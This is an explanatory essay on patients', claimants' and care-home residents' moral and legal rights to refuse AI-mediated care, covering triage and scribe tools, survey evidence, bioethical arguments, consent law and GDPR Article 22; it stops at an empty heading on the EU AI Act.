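# Refusing AI-mediated care in health, welfare and eldercare

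## What is a person refusing when they refuse AI-mediated care?

AI-mediated care is any health, welfare or eldercare service in which software sorts, decides, records, monitors or assists, alone or alongside staff. The term covers a chatbot that questions a patient about a cough, and equally a formula that turns an assessor's form into a number of paid care hours. Hospitals, benefit offices and care homes now run such systems, often as the ordinary way into the service. Somebody who would rather do without them has first to work out what she is declining, because the software does several quite different jobs:

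- Triage, the sorting of requests for care by urgency and by the service that should handle them. Stan (2026), in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, reported plans for the patient app of England's National Health Service (NHS) to direct people to a family doctor, a pharmacy or an emergency department.
- Diagnosis support. A hospital model flags a patient whose blood results suggest early sepsis.
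- Note-taking. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to check.
- Eligibility and budget decisions. A program scores a claimant's answers and sets her weekly hours of home care.
- Monitoring. A motion sensor alerts a daughter when her father has not left his bedroom by ten.
- Physical or social assistance. A robot helps to lift a care-home resident out of a chair, or makes conversation with her in the afternoon.

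Some of these systems are rule-based algorithms, which involve no machine learning. They apply instructions that somebody wrote in advance (if the applicant can dress herself, subtract four hours), whereas a machine-learning system derives its own from past cases. This difference usually matters much less to the person receiving the result than to engineers. With either kind of system, she cannot see how the result was produced, staff may be unable to explain it or depart from it, and she wants somebody to look at her case without the system. Rule-based algorithms therefore count here as well.

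Such tools are also not new. In *Disclosure Without Control*, the physician Ashoo (2026) lists computerised readings of heart tracings, risk calculators and drug-interaction alerts among the aids that doctors have long used without telling patients. Under a definition this broad, hardly any modern appointment is free of software, and no practice could satisfy a patient who wanted all of it removed, so it is necessary to ask which part the patient objects to.

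### Five things a person may want to refuse

Take a woman of 80 in England who telephones her doctor's surgery because she has felt dizzy for three days.

A patient who telephones her GP practice because she dislikes web forms is so far refusing only the digital channel. *The National Health Service (General Medical Services Contracts) Regulations 2015*, as since amended, require a practice to "offer and promote" an online consultation tool, but do not require patients to use it. NHS England's *GP access language guide*, which recommends wording to surgeries, lists three ways of getting in touch (an online form, a call or a visit) and adds: "Pick the option that suits you best." But the receptionist may ask her the same triage questions as the online form and type in her answers. Practice365's *How to submit an online request to your GP Practice* (2024), a guide for patients, expressly provides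 for a receptionist to complete the form on a caller's behalf. Any software behind the form then processes the request as if she had typed it herself.

She might object instead to the use of her data. If she asks the surgery to keep her record away from the software company and it agrees, the tool can still rank her call from what she says this morning. Her data can also be used without the tool. A care navigation diagram from NHS England (2025) has staff weigh a patient's answers alongside "risk stratification information", meaning scores that sort a practice's patients by their likely need for care. A practice can compute these scores from its records before she calls, so keeping the triage tool out of her call does not remove them.

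She may instead object to the tool itself, and want a nurse rather than a computer to rank her dizziness. One of NHS England's *Example phone messages and call scripts* comes close to offering this. In a recorded greeting, the senior doctor explains that reception staff will ask about the caller's problem and then says, "You do not have to do this." But a caller who chooses not to answer gives the receptionist less to go on and doesn't necessarily get a different route. Even if a nurse takes the call and sorts it by her own judgement, without the triage tool, the doctor who sees the patient on Thursday may still have an AI scribe running.

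A fourth possibility is that she objects only to a solely automated decision, one in which no human plays a meaningful part. Such decisions are the main trigger for protection in European data law. In NHS England's diagram, the next step after gathering information rests on "clinical judgement" or "a clinically approved protocol". By that description, she already has what she wants. Whether she has it in practice depends on how far the receptionist merely passes on what the screen shows, which she cannot tell over the phone. Even if a doctor reads every request carefully, the form, the data and the ranking remain.

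The last thing she can refuse is a device in her home, a fall sensor that the surgery suggests after the appointment. Unlike a telephone call, which is over in minutes, the sensor runs day and night and may also pick up her visitors. If she turns it down, she will still face the same questions when she next calls. She can also accept it, because she is frightened of lying on the floor all night, and still refuse to use the web form.

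These distinctions matter because a service can grant one refusal and describe it as choice in general. A surgery that keeps its telephone line open may have preserved only a choice of channel. Confusing the different refusals can also work against the patient. Someone who says "no AI" may only want to speak to a human being, which costs little to provide, and may inadvertently turn down a tool she would have welcomed.

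### Refusal beforehand and review afterwards

The default route is the path into or through a service that a person follows unless she asks for another. In English general practice, the default can be the way requests are sorted, even when patients choose freely between a form, the telephone and the front desk. During the pandemic, NHS England's *Advice on how to establish a remote ‘total triage’ model* (2020) described how practices could set up a system in which every patient who makes contact "first provides some information", by telephone or online. If a surgery works this way and runs the answers through software, patients follow the same default whichever channel they choose.

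Such a default can depend on the patient's wishes in two ways. Under an opt-out, the surgery uses the system unless she declines it. Under an opt-in, it uses the system only if she has first agreed. The two differ in how the surgery treats her silence, and since a dizzy woman on the telephone is unlikely to raise the matter herself, the choice between them will often decide whether the system is used. Neither arrangement is worth much without a human alternative, a staffed route to the same service in which the declined system plays no part. A nurse who works from a printed protocol meets this condition, but a receptionist who types the caller's answers into the tool does not. Even with the nurse, a patient whose real complaint is that she is being sorted by rule will not feel she has gained much.

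Services often offer human review or human override instead. In human review, a person reconsiders a decision after a system has made it. Human override allows a staff member to replace the system's result with their own judgement. Patients can ask for an override, but only staff can make one.

Suppose the tool classes the dizziness as routine and the surgery offers an appointment in two weeks. Review starts when the woman complains. By then the tool has processed her answers, she may have waited some days, and she has had to suspect a mistake and find out whom to ask. The reviewer also starts from the ranking on the screen and needs a reason to depart from it. The main difference between review and refusal is that she would not have needed to show an error if she had been able to refuse beforehand. A person may reasonably decline a perfectly accurate tool because she wants a human being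 to listen to her, and review cannot help her because there is no mistake to correct. Review also doesn't fit the scribe or the fall sensor very well, because there she objects to being listened to or watched, and there may be no decision to reconsider.

Unlike refusal, review can help people who had no objection to the tool until it went wrong, and it lets them keep the faster route in the meantime. It may well be the better protection for someone who is worried about a wrong answer. But because review happens after the machine has handled a case, it comes too late for someone who does not want a machine to handle her case at all.

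### Knowing that there is something to refuse

All of this assumes that the woman knows the software is there. The best recent evidence on whether patients know is a survey of 3,488 US adults that the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, conducted between 22 and 28 June 2026. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reported that 16% said a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care, 37% said no provider had, and 46% were not sure. People with a postgraduate degree were more likely to say yes than those with a high school diploma or less (25% against 11%), but about as likely to be unsure (48% against 46%).

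Doctors give a very different picture. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 81% of physicians reported "any awareness or use" of AI in their practice. That total combines the 72% who picked at least one use from a list of seventeen with the 9% who were uncertain which uses their practice offered. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, describes all 81% as using AI, "more than double the 2023 rate" of 38%. But the 2023 questionnaire had no option for doctors who were uncertain. The share who named a use still rose steeply, from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026, though the list of uses also grew from fifteen to seventeen.

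Ashoo points out that the surveys measure different things, so even the 72% cannot be compared directly with Pew's 16%. The most common use among the physicians, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care, which a doctor can do without entering any patient information. Only 17% reported using AI to assist diagnosis. The 28% who used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes are probably more relevant, because that work arises at nearly every appointment. Ashoo also cites federal data in which 71% of hospitals reported in 2024 that they had predictive AI built into their electronic records. These figures make it likely that a fair number of the 37% who said no were mistaken, though they do not provide a true rate of exposure for correcting the patients' answers.

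In the Pew Research Center survey, 72% of respondents said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about AI in their care. Among people aged 65 and over, the figure was 76%, according to the appendix. About eight in ten respondents wanted to know when AI analyses a scan, makes a diagnosis or explains a laboratory result, 72% when it takes notes, and 56% even when it schedules an appointment.

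However, people who are told that AI was used in their care may still not understand how. Among those who knew that a provider had used it, 22% said they understood how it was used extremely or very well, and 32% said not too well or not at all. A patient in the second group would struggle to say which of the five things she wanted to refuse.

Pew Research Center (2026) also asked about control, specifically how much of a say people think they have over whether a provider uses AI in their care. "Not too much" drew 34% and "none" 20%, which Pew combines as 53% after rounding. Asked whether they were comfortable with the say they had, 63% wanted more and 21% were comfortable. These answers reflect beliefs, and some of the 53% may be wrong, since a doctor might well switch off the AI scribe for anyone who asked. But a patient who believes she has no say is unlikely to ask, so the belief alone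 can keep her from refusing.

Ashoo cites a test for when providers should disclose their use of AI tools, which Mello and colleagues proposed in the medical journal *JAMA*. Under this test, the duty to notify patients depends on how serious the physical risk is and how far patients have a meaningful opportunity to act on the notice. The second condition is sensible, since a notice nobody can act on does little good, but it risks becoming circular when applied to refusal. Whether patients can act on the notice depends partly on whether the service has kept a human alternative. A service that removes the alternative therefore weakens its own duty to mention the tool, and patients who don't know about the tool won't ask for the alternative to be restored.

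Pew's second report from the same survey gives only indirect evidence of how many people would refuse AI-mediated care if they knew about it and could refuse. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% were uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, while 30% were comfortable. Answers varied by task. For translation, 78% were open to AI, with 52% wanting a human to do the final review and 26% willing to let it work alone. Most of these people would keep the tool but object to the fourth thing on the woman's list, the decision without a human. By contrast, 46% wanted AI to have no part in deciding insurance claims, and only 5% would leave the decision to AI alone.

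People are also uneasy for reasons other than accuracy. According to a local news summary of the survey, *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), 51% expected AI to worsen the privacy of health information and 47% expected it to worsen relations between patients and providers. Human review of a diagnosis would not obviously relieve either worry.

Discomfort in a poll is a poor predictor of refusal in a consulting room, where the doctor is waiting for an answer. The consent rates that clinics record for AI scribes are a better guide. The people who refuse will not necessarily be mostly old. In *Appendix* (Pasquini, 2026), published with the October report, 57% of people aged 65 and over were uncomfortable with their doctor using AI, compared with 68% of adults under 30.

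## Is there a moral right to refuse AI in one's care?

A moral right to refuse AI in one's care would be stronger than a preference, which a doctor may or may not go along with. If a patient had this right, her doctor would owe it to her to comply even if he thought her refusal foolish, and she would have grounds for complaint if he ignored it.

Most later writers on the question start from an argument that the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm published in *Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy* in 2020. They apply it to diagnosis and treatment planning, and they count both rule-based systems and machine learning as AI. Hatherley (2023) restates the argument at length in *Data over dialogue*, a doctoral thesis on AI and the doctor-patient relationship.

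### Ploug and Holm's argument

Ploug and Holm give three grounds for the right. The first is the doctor's role in working out what a patient wants. The best treatment often depends on the patient's values, which a doctor can learn by talking to her. An AI system that cannot hold a meaningful, open-ended conversation about those values may recommend something that goes against them. They argue that as long as systems lack this ability, she is entitled to keep them out of her diagnosis and treatment. Hatherley mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments by how likely they were to prolong life, although some patients would give up months of life to feel better in the time they have. Ploug and Holm doubt that a system could infer a patient's values from data instead, because medical records seldom contain them, people manage the impression they give on social media,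 and preferences change.

This argument for a right to refuse is weaker than it was in 2020, because a language model can now ask a patient what she hopes for and fears, and a hospital could take her answers into account before any system ranked her treatments. A defender might reply that no conversation with a machine is meaningful. That is a different objection, about who is listening, and it would apply even if the recommendation suited her perfectly.

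Another argument for a right to refuse is that patients should be able to choose whether to risk being harmed by a biased AI system. AI systems can treat some groups of patients worse than others, and doctors have trouble detecting this because they cannot see how a system reached its result. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, cite a widely used prediction algorithm with a racial bias. Correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients in a care programme for people at high risk from 17.7% to 46.5%.

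Doctors are biased too, but Ploug and Holm reply that colleagues, consent requirements, training in ethics and law, and fear for their reputations all hold doctors in check. On their view, a patient may refuse AI if she has good reason to think that the checks on its biases are weaker. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, doubts that they are weaker. He argues that the checks on doctors have not worked particularly well, and that several of them also apply to AI, since a decision-support tool works alongside a clinician and its makers risk lawsuits and lost customers. He adds that experts tend to distrust algorithms, so a doctor may be more likely to act on her own bias than on the machine's. The argument therefore depends on facts about the particular tool and clinic. A patient from a group on which nobody has properly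 tested the tool may well have the good reason that Ploug and Holm require, even if other patients at the same clinic do not.

The remaining ground does not depend on any risk to the patient herself. She may have what Ploug and Holm call a rational concern about AI's effects on society, a belief about the future that is at least minimally plausible and that passes as reasonable in public debate. She may fear that doctors will lose their skills, that AI systems will monopolise diagnosis, or that medicine will become less humane. Ploug and Holm offer five reasons for letting her act on it:

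- A democratic society should be responsive to its citizens' rational concerns and let them act on these.
- Acting on such a concern is an exercise of personal autonomy, which liberal societies promote.
- Health services already accommodate minority convictions, such as those of Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds.
- Refusals might reduce or prevent the harms that people fear.
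- Rational concerns respond to evidence, which gives society both an ethical and an intellectual reason to let people act on them.

These grounds support rights of different strengths. Ploug and Holm distinguish a weak right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning carried out entirely by an AI system from a strong right to refuse any AI involvement. The arguments from values and from bias support only the weak right, because a doctor can address both concerns by talking to the patient and scrutinising the system's output. Only the argument from social concern supports the strong right, because a patient who fears that AI will deskill doctors still has reason to object even if her own doctor checks the output carefully.

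Hatherley thought in his thesis that the weak right applied to few cases, because the systems on the market assisted clinicians and he saw no near prospect of AI doing the whole job. That is no longer a safe assumption. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (Yu, 2026) cites a pilot programme in Utah in which autonomous AI handles prescription renewals.

The strong right has met more resistance. Hatherley accepted it in the thesis and rejected it a year later. He points out that people have long had reasonable worries about managed care, the American arrangements under which insurers control treatment to hold down its cost, but it does not follow that patients may refuse to have their care managed. He also objects that manufacturers may build machine learning into X-ray, MRI and heart-tracing machines, so hospitals would have to keep a second set without it for patients who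 refuse.

The managed-care example does show that a reasonable worry cannot by itself oblige a hospital to reorganise. The objection about equipment is less damaging, because Ploug and Holm now say that the right covers diagnosing and planning but not AI equipment. They also say that the best justification for the right is that it protects the citizen as a political actor. This seems right, but it limits what a patient can ask for, because one patient's refusal affects the future of medicine about as much as one shopper's boycott affects a supermarket. Protecting her as a political actor is a good reason to let her protest when it costs little, but a poor reason to spend a great deal on it.

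Ploug and Holm now think that refusal may be ineffective protection against harm. It doesn't correct an inaccurate or biased system, and it denies the patient the system's benefits, so patients may stop using the right as those benefits grow. They prefer a right to a second opinion, which another independent AI system could provide. Like human review, a second opinion would help a patient who fears a mistake but not one who wants a human rather than an AI. In the lecture *AI in medicine*, however, Holm (2024) still lists a right to refuse AI and receive "human only" care alongside the right to a second opinion.

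### Pluralism and autonomy as a foundation

*Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), a reply in the same journal, accepts Ploug and Holm's conclusion but rejects their appeal to rational concern. If only rational concerns count, someone has to judge each patient's ideology or religion before honouring her refusal. The reply instead bases the right on social pluralism and individual autonomy.

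Ploug and Holm's own example supports this criticism. Doctors who respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood do not first ask whether the belief behind it fits the scientific evidence. It is hard to see why a patient who objects to AI should have to pass such a test.

Dropping the test lets in many more refusals, and the reply accordingly limits the right in at least three circumstances:

- when honouring the refusal would conflict with the doctor's obligation not to cause unnecessary harm or not to provide futile treatment;
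- when the right would cost too much to implement;
- when recognising it would deprive other patients of their own right to adequate care.

A competent adult can usually refuse even life-saving treatment. The right to refuse AI has a limit concerning harm because the patient still wants to be treated and is asking her doctor to do it with less help. If the tool adds little, he can agree in good conscience, but if he will probably miss a cancer without it, she is asking for care he believes is substandard. The right therefore shrinks as the tools improve. This is awkward for a right based on autonomy, because a person who objects out of conviction objects just as much when the tool is accurate.

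The limits that cost and other patients place on this right depend on how many people refuse and on the service's earlier decisions. A clinic that still employs triage nurses needs only ten minutes to look after a patient who refuses AI, while a clinic that has let its nurses go would have to hire one. If high cost is enough to cancel the right, managers can cancel it by cutting staff, so the cost limit needs some rule about which costs count.

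### "Do not use this on me" and "give me something else"

Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, defend a narrower right. The paper covers doctors' use of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, to summarise a case or suggest diagnoses and treatments. They argue that patients have strong claims over what doctors do to their bodies and with their information, but a less clearly established claim over the tools a doctor thinks with. The weight a refusal deserves therefore depends on the interest behind it. A patient may want to keep her record from an outside company, want a human to oversee the decision, or doubt that anyone has tested the model on people like her.

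Temsah and colleagues then distinguish two claims the patient might make. In a negative claim, she asks the doctor not to use her data in the model or not to involve AI in her care. This can carry substantial moral weight, particularly where privacy or an important automated decision is at stake. In a positive claim, she asks the institution to treat her another way, which takes staff, time and equipment. Temsah and colleagues consider this harder to justify, and they deny that a refusal necessarily obliges a hospital to maintain a complete parallel service without AI.

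Their advice to doctors follows from the distinction. The doctor should find out what the patient means by AI and what worries her, and tell her what the model does and whether her information leaves the institution. He should work out which uses he can drop safely and without disproportionate demands on resources, then explain the alternatives and their drawbacks, and record what he and the patient agree.

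The distinction between a negative claim (not to have AI used on you) and a positive claim (to have a person do the task instead) works well for an AI scribe. The doctor can meet the negative claim by switching the scribe off and typing his own note, which takes a few minutes. The distinction works much less well for a triage tool that every caller must go through. Refusing the tool achieves nothing unless a person sorts the request instead, so honouring the negative claim means honouring the positive one too. The distinction is least helpful where software is the default route into a service, which is also where refusal matters most.

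Temsah and colleagues advise that refusal should not lead to disadvantage or to a reduction in otherwise appropriate care. They also expect doctors to warn patients of slower review, or of "the absence of an equivalent non-LLM service". These statements are compatible only if "disadvantage" means something like punishment, and a patient who waits three weeks longer may still feel disadvantaged.

### The comparison with trainee surgeons

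Temsah and colleagues compare the use of an LLM to operations where a trainee takes part, where one surgeon's operations overlap, or where one team member stands in for another. They find refusing a blood test a weaker comparison for refusing an LLM, because the model is not a separate intervention. Patients have a recognised interest in knowing who takes a meaningful part in their care.

As the comparison with trainees shows, a patient can reasonably object to a participant in her care without claiming they are incompetent. She may still want the surgeon she chose, even if the trainee is excellent. American courts have given this some support. Hatherley's thesis cites *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a New Jersey ruling that a patient may refuse a substitute surgeon.

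The comparison with refusing a trainee fits badly in other respects. A patient who refuses a trainee is treated by a more experienced surgeon, so she loses nothing clinically and may gain, whereas refusing AI leaves her with the same doctor and less help. A trainee can also leave the room, but Temsah and colleagues concede that an LLM may be involved in the notes, information searches, risk scores and treatment options all at once, which makes it difficult to say where its participation ends. The effects on other patients differ too. If everybody refused trainees, there would soon be no surgeons, but patients who refuse AI give doctors practice in working without it, a skill that Temsah and colleagues worry doctors may lose.

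The legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, whom Hatherley quotes, instead compares an AI system's advice to other inputs to a doctor's thinking, such as "vague memories from a medical school lecture" or the latest research in a journal. A patient is not usually thought to have a right to forbid her doctor to use these. Unlike them, however, an AI system assesses the particular patient and may pass her record to a company.

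The better comparison depends on what the tool does. Software that looks up drug interactions is like the journal, and a patient has little ground for objecting to it. A system that reads a scan in place of a radiologist, or questions a caller in place of a nurse, is much more like the substitute surgeon, so she has a stronger claim to refuse it. Unfortunately, these are also the cases where someone else has to do the work if she refuses.

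### A right with nothing to choose instead

A right to refuse AI may be worth very little if nobody is available to do the work instead. *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (Smith and Ives, 2025) reports this objection from a pilot survey run at the University of Bristol in May and June 2024. The survey showed 42 people, mostly patients and health professionals, draft rules for clinicians who use AI. One rule was that patients with the capacity to decide can reject AI in their care. Many respondents supported it, even for unwise refusals, but several wondered what it would amount to once AI was standard. "If they say no, then what? No treatment?" wrote one, about a neighbouring rule on consent. Another wrote that without an equally available option "it's not really a right that can be enacted". A third imagined a time when AI routinely reads scans and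 the people who used to read them have left or lost the skill.

Smith and Ives recruited their 42 respondents through social media and existing networks, and do not claim that the sample is representative. The survey therefore cannot show how common the objection is, but the objection does not depend on how many people share it. Yu argues for the same conclusion: "A right to refuse is meaningful only when a clinically reasonable alternative exists." However, Yu would give patients access to such an alternative only where it is legally and clinically feasible.

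Holm distinguishes liberty, by which he means the range of options open to a person, from autonomy, her freedom to choose among them. A hospital with no human-only option restricts a patient's liberty even if it explains everything to her and accepts whatever she decides. It also cannot treat her attendance as agreement. Bioethics Today's *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning* rejects the idea that patients consent implicitly once AI is the medical standard, and the idea is even less plausible if they had nowhere else to go.

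However, a right to refuse can still have value when there is no alternative. A Jehovah's Witness's right to refuse a transfusion matters a great deal to him even when nothing could replace it, because he wants to keep the blood out of his body. A patient who stops a company from receiving her record also gets what she asked for, even if she gets nothing else. The right becomes empty when a patient wants the care and objects only to the software she has to use to get it, because she can then refuse the software only by giving up the care.

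This is a serious problem for the view that positive claims are weaker than negative ones. Suppose a hospital replaced its triage nurse with a tool last year. The hospital can call a patient's request for a nurse a demand for an extra service. The patient can reply, at least as fairly, that she is asking for the service she used to have, and that the hospital created the need by withdrawing it. The distinction between negative and positive claims can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about the baseline for deciding what counts as extra.

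The objections to a positive claim, meaning a claim to be given a human alternative, mostly apply to a large one. Hatherley argues against making hospitals run parallel systems, as do Temsah and colleagues, and the cost is a real consideration. But a service can offer a human alternative on a much smaller scale, for example by having a nurse take calls on weekday mornings. The arguments leave room for a duty of about that size, under which a service that has made software the default route to something important should keep a reasonable human alternative for those who ask.

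### Welfare and eldercare

These writers all focus on medicine, where a patient who dislikes her GP practice's software can sometimes change practices or put off treatment. A benefit claimant usually has only one office that can pay her, and if she refuses to deal with it, she can't pay the rent.

The argument from values applies poorly to cash benefits, because the law sets the conditions and a caseworker is not supposed to help a claimant work out what she wants from her pension. The argument suits home care better, since an assessor with four hours a week to allocate needs to know whether a woman would rather have help with washing or with getting out of the house. The argument from bias applies to both with little change. But the comparison with surgeons fails in welfare, because nobody has a right to choose her benefits officer. This is reasonable, since public money should be paid on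 the same terms whoever decides, and a department may argue that a single program treats claimants more equally than a hundred caseworkers would.

A welfare claimant's refusal also affects other people more directly than a patient's does. A patient who declines a diagnostic tool bears most of the risk herself, but a claimant allowed to refuse every automated check might do so to hide her income. So in welfare, the arguments support a claim to have a person make the decision, but not a claim to avoid verification.

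On the other hand, the absence of another provider strengthens the positive claim. A private clinic that offers only AI-assisted care can send an unwilling patient elsewhere. The state cannot do this when it is the only source of a benefit, and it designed the only way to get that benefit. Ploug and Holm's appeal to the citizen as a political actor is also more convincing here, because she is objecting to how her own government makes decisions about her. But she can refuse in protest only if she can do so without losing the benefit, so she needs a human alternative even more than the patient does. The state's duty still has limits, since paying extra caseworkers may leave less money for other claimants.

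In eldercare, human contact is often part of what the person needs. A diagnosis is no less correct because a machine made it, but a man whose only visitor all afternoon is a robot may feel that he has had no company. Da Ros (2026), in *The Right to Refuse AI*, bases a legal right to reject AI on the defence of human dignity in care settings, environmental protection and freedom of thought. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (2026) describes a proposed EU charter of digital patients' rights that would include a right to meaningful human contact. That right would be a positive claim from the start, because meeting it would require someone to provide the contact, not just switch off a machine.

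Older people may also be less able to use any of these rights. Yu notes that patients with cognitive impairment may be unable to refuse for themselves, and that relatives, clinicians and institutions may disagree about who decides. Autonomy firmly supports the right only while the person can say what she wants, or while others remember what she used to say. After that, someone else has to accept or refuse for her, and a daughter who sleeps better with a sensor in the house is not fully impartial about whether her mother would have wanted it.

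## What does the law allow people to refuse?

In Europe, Britain and the United States, a person can refuse treatment far more easily than she can refuse the software used in her care. She may turn down an operation for any reason or none. If she accepts the operation but objects to the program that helped plan it, the law usually entitles her only to know about the program or to have a person review its output.

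### Consent to treatment

Article 5 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty on human rights and medicine, requires a patient's free and informed consent to any intervention and lets her withdraw that consent at any time. The United Kingdom never signed the treaty, but its courts apply the same basic rule. The Council of Europe's *Report on the Application of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2024) discusses AI in light of Article 5 and calls for more information about the logic, scope and consequences of a system's recommendations.

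Consent law protects the patient's body, so it covers injections, scans and surgery. Once a patient has agreed to a biopsy, the laboratory does not generally need her consent to how it examines the tissue, and she cannot choose the method. In *Burke* (2005), the Court of Appeal in England held that a patient cannot require a doctor to give treatment that the doctor considers clinically unsuitable. A demand for a particular method of diagnosis looks even weaker.

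People who work in the health service seem to understand the position similarly. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports on workshops with 31 people, including pathologists, developers, lawyers and patient representatives. They discussed a test in which the patient swallows a sponge on a string to collect cells from the oesophagus, and a deep-learning system helps check them for changes that can precede cancer. The legal and ethical experts pointed out that the NHS does not generally let patients choose how it analyses their samples. "The NHS is not designed for choice," one participant said. The group also recognised that it may be unethical to leave patients who distrust AI with no other way to get a result.

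So a patient can refuse to swallow the sponge, but she probably can't swallow it and insist that only a pathologist look at the cells. Consent law is much more useful to a care-home resident who doesn't want a robot to lift him, because the robot would touch him. It gives almost no power to refuse to a caller whose answers go through a triage tool, and none to someone claiming a benefit.

### Disclosure without a veto

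American lawyers have tried to apply consent law more broadly. In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a Note in the *Michigan Law Review*, Rodriguez (2026) starts from *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 appeals court decision that requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider significant in deciding about her care. Rodriguez argues that this includes the fact that a nonhuman system shaped a judgement. Courts already treat comparable facts as relevant to a patient's choice, such as another surgeon stepping in, a trainee taking part or a hospital sending a scan elsewhere for reading.

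The Note's main example is radiology, where AI systems reorder the list of scans waiting to be read, flag suspected abnormalities and influence the radiologist's first impression. Rodriguez proposes requiring disclosure when AI plays a meaningful part in diagnosis or treatment rather than serving as a background tool. The rule would not require a technical explanation, give the patient a veto or oblige the hospital to keep a human-only pathway.

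Disclosure could still help some patients to refuse. A woman who learns before her scan that software will read it first can ask questions, decline the scan or look for another hospital. But the surgeon cases support more than disclosure, since a patient may refuse the substitute surgeon. Rodriguez uses them only to establish what the patient should know. This cautious use of the analogy avoids the expense of running a second radiology service without software, but it means she can object only by going elsewhere.

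Enforcement through lawsuits would also be difficult. Under *Canterbury*, a patient who sues must show that she was harmed and that a reasonable person would have decided differently if given the information. A patient whose scan was read correctly by software would have no claim, even if she would never have agreed to the software's use.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data law, comes much closer to a right to refuse. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article covers rule-based algorithms as well as machine learning, because it depends on whether the processing is automated, not on how the program works.

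The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lawyers usually call it *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions.

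Three conditions must all hold for Article 22 to apply:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the CJEU read it broadly enough to include a credit score.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. European data regulators advise that a human counts only if he has the authority and competence to change the result and considers the relevant data.
- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person similarly significantly. The GDPR's own examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Refusing a benefit plainly has legal effects. It is less clear whether giving a dizzy caller an appointment in two weeks affects her significantly enough, though a delay that endangered her health probably would.

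The dispute in *SCHUFA* was about which act counted as the decision. The agency produced the score automatically, but a bank then decided on the loan. The CJEU held that producing the score was itself a decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

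Not every score counts as a decision under the ruling. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal scholarship site, pointed out that the judges relied on the German court's description of how banks used the scores. A score that doctors or caseworkers often disregard would probably fall outside the ruling.

### Exceptions and safeguards

When all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. The CJEU called this a prohibition in principle, so the person does not have to object first. This protects people who do not know about the software better than an opt-out would. An exception applies if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. A solely automated decision may use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial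 public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards.

Only the consent exception leaves the choice to the person. If a service relies on her consent, she can withhold it, and the service then needs another legal ground or a human decision-maker. If it relies on legislation, she can't opt out, but she is entitled at least to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

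Article 21 of the GDPR adds a separate right to object, which applies even when a human makes the decision. If a service processes a person's data for a public task or for its own legitimate interests, she can object for reasons specific to her situation. The service must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests. This may be the best legal argument for someone who does not want a practice to calculate a risk score from her record, though a general dislike of algorithms may well not be enough.

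### One benefit decision, with and without a signature

Suppose a man in an EU country applies for a care allowance. He answers questions about washing, dressing and cooking, and a program scores his answers. He needs 50 points and gets 46.

In the first version, the program sends him a refusal overnight and no official sees it. All three conditions hold. The contract exception does not apply, because he is claiming under a statute. Consent is doubtful too, because he needs the money and the GDPR's recitals warn against relying on consent where a public authority has much more power than the individual. The office therefore needs legislation that authorises automated refusals and, because his answers concern his health, serves a substantial public interest. Without such legislation the refusal is unlawful, even if he never complained about the program. If the legislation exists, he can ask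 a person to reconsider his 46 points, but he cannot insist that a person assess him in the first place.

In the second version, a caseworker signs the refusal, along with 150 others that afternoon. She sees his total but not his answers. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, quotes a warning that officials may "rubber stamp" a result because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise. Her signature probably does not take the case outside Article 22, because she is not meaningfully involved, and *SCHUFA* suggests that the score itself can be the decision if she always follows it. The comparison is imperfect because *SCHUFA* involved a separate scoring company. A benefit office that calculates its own scores can explain them, so the gap that worried the judges does not arise.

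In the third version, the caseworker phones the man and learns that he can dress himself only on good days. She has the power to award him another six points and sometimes does so for other applicants. Even if she refuses him, Article 22 no longer applies, because a human made the decision. He can still appeal in the ordinary way, but he cannot use Article 22 to demand another human assessment.

None of the three versions gives him an automatic right to stop the office from calculating the score. He could object under Article 21 if the office relied on its public task, but it would probably answer that it must assess every claim on the same basis. He may also have trouble finding out whether he is in the second version or the third, because the best evidence would be how often caseworkers depart from the score, and the office holds those figures.

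### What the EU AI Act adds

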